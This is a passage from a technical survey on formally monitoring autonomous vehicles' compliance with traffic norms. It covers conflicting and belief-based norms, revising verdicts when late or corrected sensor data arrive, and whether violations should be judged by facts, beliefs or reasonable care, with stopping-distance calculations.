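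These spurious duties can also inflate the compliance figures. Waldner and colleagues count 113 of the 129 duties as enforced, but a cube that is already outside the centre meets a duty to leave it even if the cube never moves. If all 68 such cases are among the 113, the arm carried out only 45 of the 61 repairs that were actually due.

### Conflicts between norms

Two norms can conflict before a vehicle has done anything to violate either. Suppose an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind while a cyclist is riding to the car's right. One norm requires the car to move right and another forbids it, so the car will violate one of them whatever it does. Yu and Lu treat two obligations as conflicting if they contradict each other or if the circumstances make it impossible to fulfil both.

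Logics differ in how they treat the weaker of two conflicting norms. In Yu and Lu's logic, preferring one of two conflicting actions cancels the obligation to take the other, so a car that protects the cyclist has violated nothing. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) keeps both norms in force and gives each a weight. The car should then choose the lesser violation, which still counts as a violation. A compliance report on the same drive could therefore list one breach or none, depending on the logic, even when every fact is known. Rulebooks also accept a breach of a lower rule for the sake of a higher one. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a version by Censi and colleagues that ranks ethical rules above traffic law, and traffic law above customs such as zipper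 merging.

If the conflicting norms have no ranking, a sceptical logic derives neither obligation, and the car appears free to do anything. Waldner and colleagues avoid this with a separate rule that the robot arm must not move when a red sign requires the cube to be in the centre but the standing prohibition forbids it there. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance fails to give way.

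### Norms about what the vehicle believes

The car may not know whether there is a cyclist, and therefore whether its norms conflict. Engesser and Ciabattoni address this with a doxastic logic, a logic of belief, which distinguishes "the car believes there is a cyclist" from "the car cannot rule out a cyclist". A norm can use either as its condition. If the car has no view of its right side, a norm against moving right applies if its condition is that the car cannot rule out a cyclist there, but not if its condition is that the car believes there is one.

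In the paper's main example, the norms are first stated in terms of facts. Failing to move right for an emergency vehicle has a weight of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has a weight of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is none | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
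| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case because they see no basis for treating the possibilities as equally likely. Given the information available to the car, it should stay, although moving right would have been better if there is no cyclist.

They then rewrite both norms in terms of belief. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Staying now carries no penalty, either in the car's own estimate or in reality. They prove that the estimated and real penalties agree for every decision under two main conditions. The norms must be "local", meaning that they depend only on the car's own beliefs and the car knows which norms are in force. The car's beliefs must also be correct, although they may be incomplete. An existing type of solver, for weighted MaxSAT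 problems, can then find the best decision. In these problems, some constraints are compulsory and breaking any of the others carries a penalty.

The solid-line rule can be rewritten in terms of belief in the same way. If the vehicle has no belief about why the car ahead has stopped, "Do not cross unless you believe the car has broken down" forbids crossing, while "Do not cross if you believe the car is queueing" allows it. With either wording, a monitor with access to the vehicle's beliefs can always produce a verdict, which makes this approach attractive for engineers.

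However, the verdict is about a different norm. In the cyclist example, a car that blocks an ambulance beside an empty cycle lane has complied with the rewritten norms, and a car with no sensor on its right side would never have to move over. A car that wrongly believes the lane is empty and steers into a cyclist also breaks neither norm. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that beliefs are correct, but a monitor on the road cannot rely on that assumption.

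Weights also fit some exceptions better than others. They can represent an exception that creates an obligation, such as a police officer's order to cross the line, because disobeying the order carries a larger penalty than crossing. The exception for broken-down cars only permits crossing. Waiting behind the car carries no penalty and crossing still does, so a vehicle that minimises violations would wait indefinitely. An engineer would have to put the breakdown into the condition of the prohibition instead. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method, and plan to test how well it scales.

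### Legal rules inside a planner

Waldner and colleagues use legal rules to prevent violations. Their world model is a neural network that uses a camera image to predict what each possible push will do. Small trained programs, called probes, read the predicted position of the cube and the colour of a sign from the network's internal state. These readings serve as facts for the legal rules, and the planner discards any push that would move the cube into a forbidden cell.

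Entry to the centre cell is forbidden unless a sign is green. When entry was forbidden, the arm moved the cube into the centre in 7.4 per cent of the decisions where it could have done so, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign was green, so the exception changed its behaviour as intended. Overall, the cube stayed out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of runs. Replacing the probes' readings with exact positions from the simulator raised this to 93 per cent, so most of the failures came from perception rather than legal reasoning. Enlarging the cube's assumed outline by 4 centimetres raised the figure from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds.

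Better perception would not remove every doubt about compliance. In one experiment, the researchers turned the sign back to white during the run and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre when the sign changed, and in 112 of these a green sign had permitted it to be there. In those 112 runs the cube became non-compliant without moving, so a monitor needs to record which norms were in force at each moment as well as the cube's position.

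They also rescored completed runs under different readings of the ban on the centre cell, using exact positions. 94.8 per cent of the runs complied if only the cube's midpoint had to stay out of the cell, and 65.5 per cent if the whole cube did. Sensors likewise cannot settle whether a vehicle has "crossed" a solid line when one tyre touches the paint, because that depends on how the norm is read.

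### What the encodings take as known

Earlier encodings already handled the solid-line exception. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke wrote a base rule in temporal logic and added layers of exceptions. According to the survey, one layer allows crossing a solid line with caution to pass a stalled vehicle, and the monitor can record that an exception justified a manoeuvre. Manas and Paschke linked the formulas to sensor data and tested them on vehicle trajectories. The method assumes that the sensor data can show that a vehicle has stalled.

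*Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, allows the person responsible for an action to differ from whoever carries it out, so a monitor must also establish who bears the duty. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) keeps the rules in a separate program that can advise a vehicle whose own software cannot be inspected. This program depends on an accurate description of the vehicle's situation.

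| Encoding | How it represents an exception | What it assumes to be known |
|---|---|---|
| Manas and Paschke | A layer above the base rule | Whether the exception's condition holds |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | A rule with higher priority | A true or false value for every term, including "safe" |
| Yu and Lu | A counter-norm based on a stronger principle | The facts, and a ranking of principles or actions |
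| Waldner and colleagues | A rule with higher priority | That the probes' readings are correct |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | A weight or a condition | The vehicle's beliefs and the norms' weights |

The two systems from 2026 model the vehicle's information more explicitly than the earlier ones. Engesser and Ciabattoni can represent a vehicle that has no belief about a fact, although their main theorem excludes false beliefs. The system of Waldner and colleagues constantly receives false readings, but its probes always return a position, so the legal rules never receive "unknown" as an input.

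All five encodings also depend on someone having written down the relevant exceptions. Criado and colleagues state a similar assumption, that anything no norm mentions is permitted. Defeasible logic makes an omission easy to repair, since an engineer can add a rule and a priority without changing the rest. But until someone notices the gap, the monitor will report a violation every time a vehicle relies on the missing exception, and the mistake won't be detectable from the sensor data.

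## Revising a verdict when late or corrected data arrive

A verdict reported as final may still need revision if the observations behind it change. On a real vehicle, a message about second 3 may arrive at second 5, and at second 6 the software may reclassify an object it had labelled a pedestrian. A missed deadline is certain to stay missed, whatever the vehicle does next, only if the trace so far is complete and correct.

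### Three kinds of change

Suppose a monitor has judged a vehicle's entry to a crossing at 0.2 s. Three things may happen afterwards:

- A gap is filled. The monitor had no observation of the far half of the crossing at 0.2 s, and now one arrives.
- An earlier report is corrected. The camera reported the crossing clear at 0.2 s, and the report turns out to be wrong.
- The world changes. A pedestrian steps onto the crossing at 0.6 s.

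Filling a gap in the data or correcting an error can change the verdict on R1 at 0.2 s, but a pedestrian's later arrival cannot. Logicians similarly distinguish belief revision, which incorporates better information about the same situation, from belief update, which incorporates a change in the situation.

The two operations can lead to different conclusions from similar reports. Suppose the monitor has established that exactly one person is on the crossing, but not on which half. If a report places a person on the near half at that moment, the far half was empty. But if the report is that someone has just stepped onto the near half, the far half may still be occupied.

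The timestamp usually determines which operation applies. If the message "pedestrian on the crossing" arrives at 0.6 s, it bears directly on the entry at 0.2 s if it is stamped 0.2 s, but describes a later situation if it is stamped 0.6 s. A monitor that stores only arrival times will treat every late message as a change in the world and never revise earlier entries.

A later observation can still fill a gap in the earlier data, given a suitable assumption. For example, if nobody moves faster than 6 metres per second, a person who is 3 metres inside the crossing at 0.6 s was already on it when the vehicle entered.

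### One entry, three verdicts

Suppose the monitor gives a verdict immediately, using the best evidence it has. The engineer has ranked the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, above the camera. The tracker, a program that follows objects over time, may later change an object's label, and the monitor uses the newest label. All information about a given moment arrives within 2 seconds of it.

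| Time | Event | Verdict on the entry at 0.2 s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Camera reports the crossing clear, vehicle enters | Satisfied | Provisional |
| 0.6 s | Lidar record stamped 0.2 s shows a pedestrian | Violated | Provisional |
| 1.5 s | Tracker reclassifies the object as a signpost | Satisfied | Provisional |
| 2.2 s | The 2 seconds run out | Satisfied | Final, if the 2-second limit holds |

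The verdicts apply only to this norm instance, since R1 as a whole stays open until the drive ends. Both changes are corrections, because the lidar contradicts the camera and the tracker then contradicts the label on the lidar record. If a parked van had hidden the far half from the camera, the lidar record would have filled a gap instead, and a cautious monitor would have changed its verdict from "inconclusive" to "violated".

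### Waiting for late data

A monitor can avoid revising its verdict on time t by waiting until t + D to report it, provided no information about t can arrive after that. With D = 2 seconds, it reports "satisfied" at 2.2 s and never announces a violation. This wait is added to any deadline in the norm. For a siren at 3 s, the vehicle has until 13 s under R2, so the monitor reports a missed deadline at 15 s. *Monitoring Time Intervals* (2017) describes a general monitoring scheme with the detection delay as a parameter.

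D has to allow time for corrections as well as transmission. An engineer who measures only the network might find that lidar records arrive within 0.4 seconds and set D to 0.5 seconds. The monitor would then issue a final verdict of "violated" at 0.7 seconds, and the tracker's correction would arrive 0.8 seconds too late.

| | Wait for D | Answer at once and revise |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict on time t | At t + D | As soon as there is any evidence |
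| Later changes | None, if D is a true maximum | Possible until the last correction |
| Data to store | Messages from the last D seconds | Evidence and verdicts for as long as corrections may arrive |
| Message later than D | Contradicts a "final" verdict or goes unused | Causes another revision |

At 1,000 messages per second, a monitor that waits 2 seconds for late data has to store about 2,000 messages. If it accepts corrections for an hour, it has to store 3.6 million, unless it can discard the ones that no norm depends on.

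Message delays may have no true maximum. If 99.9 per cent of messages arrive within half a second, a monitor with D = 0.5 and 100 messages per second will still receive one too late about every ten seconds. Some messages never arrive, and the evidence itself may take arbitrarily long to appear, as in one of the systems that Bollig compares.

### Answering once the answer is certain

The algorithm of Basin and colleagues does not wait for a fixed time, and it does not guess. It processes messages in whatever order they arrive and reports a verdict when the evaluation of the formula yields one despite the remaining gaps. In outline, it works as follows:

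1. Begin with one gap that stretches from time 0 to infinity, in which every part of the formula is unknown.
2. When a message stamped t arrives, split the gap that contains t into the time before t, the moment t itself and the time after.
3. Delete any gap in which nothing more can have happened.
4. Enter the facts from the message at t and pass the resulting true and false values up through the formula.
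5. When the whole formula becomes true or false at some moment, report that verdict.

Each step of the algorithm only adds information, and Basin and colleagues prove that a verdict reached this way remains correct however the gaps are later filled. Late messages therefore never force this monitor to withdraw a verdict. The proof doesn't extend to corrections, because the algorithm has no step that removes a fact. Basin and colleagues assume that components report truthfully and that their messages never contradict each other, and the lidar record at 0.6 s breaks that assumption.

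*POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) illustrates the algorithm with a norm that requires an agent who issues a ticket to wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. In the example, the fourth of six messages arrives last.

| Message | Time of the event | Ticket issued by | Verdicts reported on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Alice | None |
| 2 | 92 ms | Bob | None |
| 3 | 155 ms | Charlie | Alice complied at 0 ms |
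| 5 | 180 ms | Bob | Bob violated the norm at 92 ms |
| 6 | 503 ms | Charlie | Bob complied at 180 ms |
| 4 (late) | 167 ms | Charlie | Charlie violated the norm at 155 ms and complied at 167 ms |

Message 5 shows that Bob issued two tickets within 88 milliseconds. Nothing in message 4, which is still missing, could change that. A monitor that sorted its input first would have held message 5 until message 4 arrived, and so would have reported Bob's violation at least 320 milliseconds later if the other messages were prompt. For Charlie's ticket at 155 milliseconds, a verdict of "complied" would be premature when message 6 arrives. No message received by then shows a second ticket from him within 100 milliseconds, but message 4 later shows that he did issue one.

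### How a monitor finds out that nothing is missing

Charlie's case depends on the monitor detecting that message 4 is missing. Each component numbers its messages, so a jump from 3 to 5 reveals the gap. If the numbers are consecutive, the monitor can delete the interval between the two messages without waiting for D.

With several components, a gap closes only when every component that might have acted in it has accounted for that time. A component with nothing to report would keep gaps open, so it sends occasional "alive" messages with its current count. Klaedtke's tool can also use watermarks, control messages that close gaps without sequence numbers. Sending a watermark too early has the same effect as setting D too low.

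If a component crashes permanently, the gaps after its last message stay open. The monitor can still report that a vehicle entered an occupied crossing, because that verdict depends only on events the monitor has received, but it can no longer report that a vehicle missed the deadline in R2, because it would have to know that an event did not occur. A crashed component that restarts has to restore its message count. If it may have crashed while saving the count, it can skip a number, which leaves a permanent gap but does not cause a false verdict.

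### The price of accepting messages in any order

Basin and colleagues tested their program on simulated bank records covering one minute at about 100 events per second. For the simplest rule, it took under a second with ordered messages and around two seconds with heavily shuffled ones. For the two hardest rules, running time rose rapidly as the messages became more disordered, and memory use sometimes approached 1 gigabyte. An older monitor that accepts only ordered messages was up to 1,000 times faster on comparable rules. But the older monitor reports a violation only after the rule's whole time window has passed, even when the first event in the window has already broken the rule.

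Data values such as customer numbers caused most of the slowdown. When the rules had no data values, the older monitor was less than five times faster, and messages arriving out of order made little difference to speed. Klaedtke's program builds on the same approach but is significantly faster than the earlier program, and it slows down little when messages arrive out of order.

As written, R1, R2 and R3 contain no data values. But a monitor that gives a separate verdict for each pedestrian has to track each one's identity, which moves R1 into the group that needs more computing resources. A busy crossing would need a separate test, since neither set of experiments used traffic data.

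### When the timestamps are wrong

Basin and colleagues' verdicts hold for the timestamps in the messages, which may differ from the true times. If the error has a known limit, an engineer can often write that limit into the norm. In their example, a component must acknowledge each request within 100 milliseconds, and two clocks differ by less than 1 millisecond. The adjusted formula avoids false alarms by accepting an acknowledgement stamped anywhere from 1 millisecond before the request to 101 milliseconds after it.

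For R2, if the clocks can differ by up to 0.2 seconds, a recorded gap of more than 10.2 seconds proves a violation, one of at most 9.8 seconds proves compliance, and anything in between is inconclusive.

A wider deadline doesn't help with R1, because a clock error can make it unclear whether the pedestrian or the vehicle came first. Taleb and colleagues describe a method that replaces each timestamp t with the interval from t − δ to t + δ, where δ is the largest clock error, so one trace represents many possible timelines. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014), in *On Real-Time Monitoring with Imprecise Timestamps*, identify classes of formulas for which an ordinary monitor can still handle such a trace correctly.

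Checking every order separately soon becomes impractical, because ten events can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Klaedtke's tool therefore requires every event to have a distinct timestamp, which fixes their order. He argues that the Network Time Protocol, a standard method of synchronising clocks, is good enough for events microseconds apart. This is hard to reconcile with the 1 millisecond accuracy that Basin and colleagues cite for the protocol on local networks. A millisecond is accurate enough for traffic, since a vehicle at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 centimetres in that time.

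Some messages carry no timestamp, so the monitor has to stamp them on arrival. Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* that these timestamps are accurate only if the monitor observes events immediately. They add that it rarely does, because the circuitry between the system and the monitor introduces substantial and fluctuating delays.

For a rule about the time between two events, only the variation in message delay matters once both messages have arrived. Suppose both messages for R2 travel over one channel whose delay is unknown but varies by at most 0.3 seconds. If they arrive 10.5 seconds apart, the events were at least 10.2 seconds apart, so the vehicle missed the deadline however long the delay is. If the second message has not arrived, the length of the delay also matters, because the message may still be on its way.

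### Reports that contradict each other

At 0.6 s the monitor has two reports about the same moment, "clear" from the camera and "pedestrian" from the lidar. Waiting may not resolve the conflict, so the engineer needs a rule for combining the reports.

| Rule for combining reports | Pedestrian at 0.2 s? | Verdict on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a pedestrian if either sensor reports one | Yes | Violated |
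| Accept a pedestrian only if both report one | No | Satisfied |
| Treat a conflict as unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive |

The first rule produces more false violations, and the second misses more real ones. Only the third is sound when either sensor may be wrong but at least one is right. If both can be wrong at once, the verdict would have to be "inconclusive" even when the sensors agree.

The same problem arises in computer systems when the logs of two components conflict on whether an action took place. Taleb and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Basin and others that marks such an action with a "?" and evaluates the policy in three-valued logic. The policy language can also refer explicitly to the missing knowledge, so an engineer can specify in the policy how to handle a conflict. But the method does not address how to issue new verdicts as the doubts are resolved, according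 to Basin and colleagues, and it does not cover messages that arrive out of order.

It helps to record conflicts in the data separately from gaps, even if both lead to an "inconclusive" verdict. A gap requires another observation, whereas a conflict means that at least one sensor, clock or label is wrong, so other verdicts that rely on the same source are also in doubt.

### Recomputing everything inside a window

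The event calculus is a logic for working out which facts hold at which times. An event can start a fact, which then holds until another event ends it. For R1, "steps on" starts the fact that a particular pedestrian is on the crossing, and "steps off" ends it.

Run-time systems based on the event calculus often recompute their conclusions at regular intervals, using only the events in a recent window. Suppose the window is 2 seconds long and the system recomputes every half second. At 1.0 s the window includes the lidar record, and the system concludes that the vehicle violated R1. By 2.0 s the window includes the tracker's correction, and the system concludes that the vehicle complied. The system needs no special procedure for corrections, because it derives its conclusions each time from the current list of events, which no longer contains the mistaken one.

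At 2.5 s the window covers only the time after 0.5 s, so the entry at 0.2 s has dropped out. A correction that arrived at 2.1 s would have no effect, since the last computation to include the entry ran at 2.0 s. The system is guaranteed to use a late event only if its delay is shorter than the window minus the interval between computations, here 1.5 s. A longer window tolerates longer delays, but the system then has to process each event more than the four times it does here.

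A lost event can affect verdicts long after the window has closed, because the system carries forward the facts that hold at the start of each window. It does this to keep track of pedestrians who stepped on more than 2 seconds ago. If a "steps off" event arrives too late, the system still records the pedestrian as on the crossing, and every vehicle that enters afterwards appears to violate R1. If a "steps on" event arrives too late, the system misses real violations until the next event about that pedestrian. An engineer can limit these errors by having the sensors periodically report the full state of the crossing as well as the changes.

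The algorithm of Basin and colleagues can handle a correction in a similar way, although they do not propose it for this purpose. They suggest that a monitor should log its messages so that it can restart after a crash and replay them in any order. After a correction, an engineer could restart the monitor and replay the log with the mistaken message replaced. Klaedtke's tool can export and import its internal state, so the replay could start from a copy saved just before the mistaken message arrived.

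Whichever method the engineer chooses, the same set of messages should eventually lead to the same verdicts. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a monitor whose inputs arrive at different speeds and with varying delays. They show that every possible run of the monitor implements the specification's meaning. Without such a guarantee, two monitors that received the same data over different networks could reach permanently different verdicts on the same drive.

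### What the record of a verdict has to contain

When the tracker relabels its object as a signpost at 1.5 s, the monitor has to find every verdict that relied on the old label. A log that contains only "R1 violated" gives it no way to do so. The entry made at 0.6 s would need at least the following:

| Field | Content at 0.6 s | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Camera report; lidar record of object 17, labelled "pedestrian" | Finding the verdicts that a correction affects |
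| Assumptions | Lidar outranks the camera; nothing arrives more than 2 s late | Finding the verdicts that a failed assumption affects |
| Time judged | 0.2 s | Deciding whether new information concerns this verdict |
| Time of judgement | 0.6 s | Reconstructing which verdict was current when the vehicle acted |
| Dependent verdicts | Duty to file an incident report | Passing a withdrawal on |

All three verdicts on the entry concern 0.2 s, so the time of issue is needed to show which is the latest. Explaining why the vehicle braked at 0.8 s requires the verdict issued at 0.6 s, even though the monitor has since withdrawn it. The monitor should therefore add each new verdict to the record without overwriting the old ones.

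A monitor should record the assumptions behind each verdict as well as the evidence. If a message arrives 3 seconds late, the assumed 2-second limit on delays is false, and every verdict that was final because of it becomes provisional again. Most of these verdicts are probably still correct, but the monitor has to recheck them to find out which. Recording the limit with each verdict that relied on it lets the monitor recheck only those. The "out of model" verdict of Cimatti and colleagues signals that observations contradict an assumption, but it doesn't by itself identify the past verdicts to recheck.

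When breaching one norm triggers another, the verdict on the second depends on the verdict on the first. Suppose a vehicle that breaks R1 must file an incident report within a minute. When the monitor withdraws the violation at 1.5 s, it must also withdraw the duty to report. Otherwise, it will record a second violation when the minute is up, for failing to report a breach that did not occur.

Records cannot grow forever, so the engineer eventually has to delete the evidence behind a verdict. After that, the monitor can no longer revise the verdict, even if a correction shows that it was wrong. It would therefore be more accurate to mark the verdict as "closed" than as "final".

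### Verdicts that flicker

When a tracker's classification of an object is uncertain, the object's label may change several times a second. If the monitor issues each verdict immediately, its verdict on the entry at 0.2 s will alternate between "satisfied" and "violated", and a vehicle that reacts to each change will repeatedly brake and release.

One remedy is to announce a change only after the new label has held for some time. If the tracker issues ten labels per second and the monitor requires five in a row, short-lived changes disappear, but every genuine correction takes effect 0.4 seconds later. The monitor can also use two thresholds, announcing a violation when its probability rises above 90 per cent and withdrawing it only when the probability falls below 50 per cent. Or it can return "inconclusive" until the label settles, which reflects the uncertainty most accurately but leaves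 the vehicle without guidance. In each case the monitor should still record every change, since frequent changes in an object's label are a sign of unreliable evidence.

Verdicts can alternate without flickering in this sense. If a vehicle's speed wavers around 50 km/h, the monitor will issue a mixture of "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts for R3, but each concerns a different second and none is withdrawn. Smoothing these verdicts would hide real violations.

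### Acting before the verdict is final

Withdrawing a verdict does not undo its effects. If the vehicle brakes hard at 0.6 s and another car runs into it, the correction at 1.5 s comes too late. The first verdict was also risky because "satisfied" gave the vehicle no reason to slow down between 0.2 and 0.6 s.

How long a monitor should wait before acting on a verdict depends on the action. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds, so emergency braking usually has to rely on a provisional verdict. Penalties can wait, and a fine based on the verdict from 0.6 s would have punished a vehicle for passing a signpost. Dastani and colleagues describe monitoring as the foundation for both sanctions and interventions that halt a program or change its actions, and these uses call for different standards. Minor, reversible responses, such as slowing slightly or taking another camera image,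 suit a provisional verdict best because little is lost if the monitor withdraws it.

A withdrawal also has to reach every recipient of the original verdict, such as the vehicle's planner, the fleet operator or an insurer. These messages can also arrive late or out of order. If the operator receives the "satisfied" verdict issued at 1.5 s before the delayed "violated" verdict issued at 0.6 s, the older verdict may replace the newer one. If each message includes the time of judgement, the operator's system can ignore any verdict older than the one it already has.

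## What counts as a violation when the vehicle could not know

A lidar record that arrives late can prove that a pedestrian was on the crossing when the vehicle drove onto it, but the vehicle did not have that record when it had to decide. Whether the entry should count as a violation of R1 is then a question about the norm, and better data will not answer it. An engineer, a court or a regulator could judge the entry by any of these standards:

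- the facts: a pedestrian was on the crossing;
- the system's belief: the world model contained a pedestrian on the crossing;
- reasonable care: the vehicle should have known that somebody was there, or should have allowed for it.

R1 as written uses the facts. G(ped → not enter) mentions the pedestrian and the vehicle's movement, and nothing about what the vehicle detected.

### Four entries to the crossing

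In every row below, the vehicle enters the crossing.

| Pedestrian | World model | Facts | Belief | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Present | Absent | Violated | Satisfied | Depends on whether the vehicle had reason to expect someone |
| Absent | Present | Satisfied | Violated | Violated, unless the vehicle had good reason to discount the detection |
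| Absent | Absent | Satisfied | Satisfied | Depends on how much of the crossing was in view |

The second row covers very different events. If the software misclassified a pedestrian in plain view as a lamp post, the vehicle should have recognized her. If she was standing behind the parked van, none of the vehicle's sensors could have detected her, and the remaining question is whether the vehicle should have approached the van more slowly.

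In the third row, the vehicle mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a person and drives at it. Nobody is in danger, but a planner that drives at what it believes is a person will sooner or later hit someone. The last row includes a vehicle that crosses at 50 km/h with the far half hidden and happens to hit no one. Only the care standard counts this as a violation.

### The case for and against each standard

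The facts standard protects the pedestrian, whose claim not to be run over does not depend on the car's software. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to buy better sensors, and a street camera can settle the verdict when the vehicle's own data cannot. But no vehicle can follow the standard directly, because a vehicle can act only on the information it has. The verdict also depends on luck, so a cautious vehicle can be found in violation while a reckless one is cleared. The onboard monitor will often have to return "inconclusive" because it lacks the same fact that the planner lacked.

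A monitor with access to the vehicle's world model can always apply the belief standard. This helps to locate faults, because a vehicle that detected a pedestrian and drove on has a planning defect, while one that detected nothing has a perception problem. But as a measure of compliance, the standard gives better results to vehicles with worse sensors. Suppose two vehicles each approach 1,000 occupied crossings. One misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, the other misses 30 per cent, and both fail to stop for 1 per cent of the pedestrians they detect. They commit 109 and 307 violations judged by the facts, but 9 and 7 judged by what they believed.

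A manufacturer could improve that record further, without changing the hardware, by raising the probability at which the vehicle counts as "believing" there is a pedestrian. A world model holds probabilities, so somebody has to choose this threshold. A 39 per cent chance counts as a belief if the threshold is 30 per cent but not if it is 50.

Reasonable care avoids both problems because it depends on what the vehicle had reason to expect, but the standard is vague. "Should have known" may mean that the software overlooked information in the vehicle's sensor data, or that the manufacturer chose not to fit a better sensor that would have supplied the information. Someone also has to decide which speeds and risks are reasonable, and after a collision almost any speed looks too high. A monitor can apply the standard only after an engineer or a legislator has defined it in measurable terms.

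### Duty under ignorance in ethics

Philosophers have argued about the same choice in general terms. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) distinguishes fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in a world where what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe is true. Others speak of objective, subjective and evidence-relative duty.

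Jackson (1991) gives the best-known argument against judging what someone ought to do by the facts, in *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which. By the facts, she ought to prescribe the drug that cures, and she knows that this isn't A, yet A is obviously the right choice.

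Slowing down beside a parked van has the same structure. If somebody is behind the van, the vehicle should have stopped, and if nobody is, it could have kept its speed. Slowing is never the best action given the facts, but it is often sensible when the vehicle cannot tell whether somebody is there.

In *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation*, Graham (2010) defends the facts standard against this example. On his view, a conscientious doctor cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than small ones, so she accepts the minor wrong of prescribing A to avoid the risk of killing. Thomson (1986) writes in *Imposing Risks* that when someone asks her what he ought to do, she investigates his situation and not just his beliefs about it. If a bystander who can see behind the van shouts "stop", the advice isn't wrong just because the driver cannot see the pedestrian.

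The bystander's advice supplies new information before the act, whereas a compliance report assesses the act afterwards. One can hold that the vehicle acted wrongly, judged by the facts, and still deny that it or its maker deserves blame. But an operator who wants to know how the vehicle should drive in future needs a standard the vehicle can apply with its sensors, which favours judging by the evidence available to the vehicle.

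Zimmerman (2008) holds in *Living with Uncertainty* that one should choose the option with the best prospects given the evidence, which depend on how severe each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. In the earlier example, the chance of a pedestrian after one "clear" report was 0.53 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the crossing is empty, and a test based only on reasonable belief would let the vehicle drive on. On Zimmerman's view, a small chance of killing someone can outweigh a near-certain delay, as it does with alarm thresholds.

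A vehicle can also get evidence it does not yet have. It may see past the van by creeping forward a metre, so a reasonable standard would sometimes require it to look before it decides.

### Stopping within the visible distance

Traffic laws have long limited how fast people may drive when they cannot see far ahead. Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty of 1968, requires drivers to be able to stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Section 3 of the German road traffic regulations (the StVO) also requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be endangered, they must be able to stop within half that distance, because an oncoming driver may need the other half to stop.

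The permitted speed follows from the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The vehicle covers v·t metres before the brakes act and v²/(2a) metres while braking. With a reaction time t of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 6 m/s², solving for v gives these limits:

| Clear view ahead | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 69 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h |
| 2 m | 10 km/h |

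Halving the view reduces the speed by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The limits depend heavily on grip. If the road allows braking at only 3 m/s², the limit for a 20-metre view falls to 34 km/h.

If a rule requires a vehicle to be able to stop within the length of road in view, a monitor can check compliance without establishing whether anyone was hidden behind a van. It needs the vehicle's speed, its braking ability and the length of road in view, all of which the vehicle can estimate. At 50 km/h the stopping distance is 23 metres, so a vehicle with a 20-metre view breaks the rule even if the road is empty. If the estimate of the view could be 2 metres too long, the monitor should use 18 metres, which lowers the highest speed the rule allows to 43 km/h.

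The rule also reverses the incentive created by the belief standard. A vehicle with a worse sensor can't see as far, so it has to drive more slowly. This works only if the vehicle distinguishes road it has observed to be clear from road it has no data about. If the sensor misses a pedestrian and records the area as clear, the vehicle will still drive too fast.

### A pedestrian behind an obstacle

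A vehicle that can see far along its lane may still not see someone about to step into it from the side. Suppose a row of parked vans stands s metres from the vehicle's path, and a pedestrian hidden behind them walks out at w metres per second. She becomes visible at the edge of the vans and reaches the vehicle's path s/w seconds later.

If the vehicle is far enough away to stop, it stops. If it is too close to stop, it has to pass before she arrives. The worst position is just inside the stopping distance d, from which the vehicle needs d/v seconds to pass. Since d/v = t + v/(2a), the front of the vehicle will never hit her if

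v ≤ 2a(s/w − t).

| Gap | Walking at 1.5 m/s | Running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 22 km/h | No speed is safe |
| 2 m | 36 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 65 km/h | 22 km/h |

The formula leaves out pedestrians who walk into the side of the vehicle, and it assumes that the vehicle always chooses correctly between braking and passing. But it shows that moving over by a metre can help more than a large reduction in speed. The result also depends heavily on how fast hidden pedestrians are assumed to move. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the vehicle may drive at 22 km/h if they walk but may not pass at all if they run. A vehicle that had to allow for every possible runner could not use most residential streets.

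### What a vehicle may assume about people it cannot see

Engineers therefore need a convention about which hidden behaviour a vehicle must allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, defines safe distances and the correct response when a distance becomes unsafe, and one of its five basic rules is to be careful where visibility is limited. The vehicle may assume that hidden road users move no faster than a reasonable limit. If another car is exceeding that limit at or after its "exposure time", the moment it first becomes visible, and the automated vehicle is not, the other car is responsible for a collision under the model.

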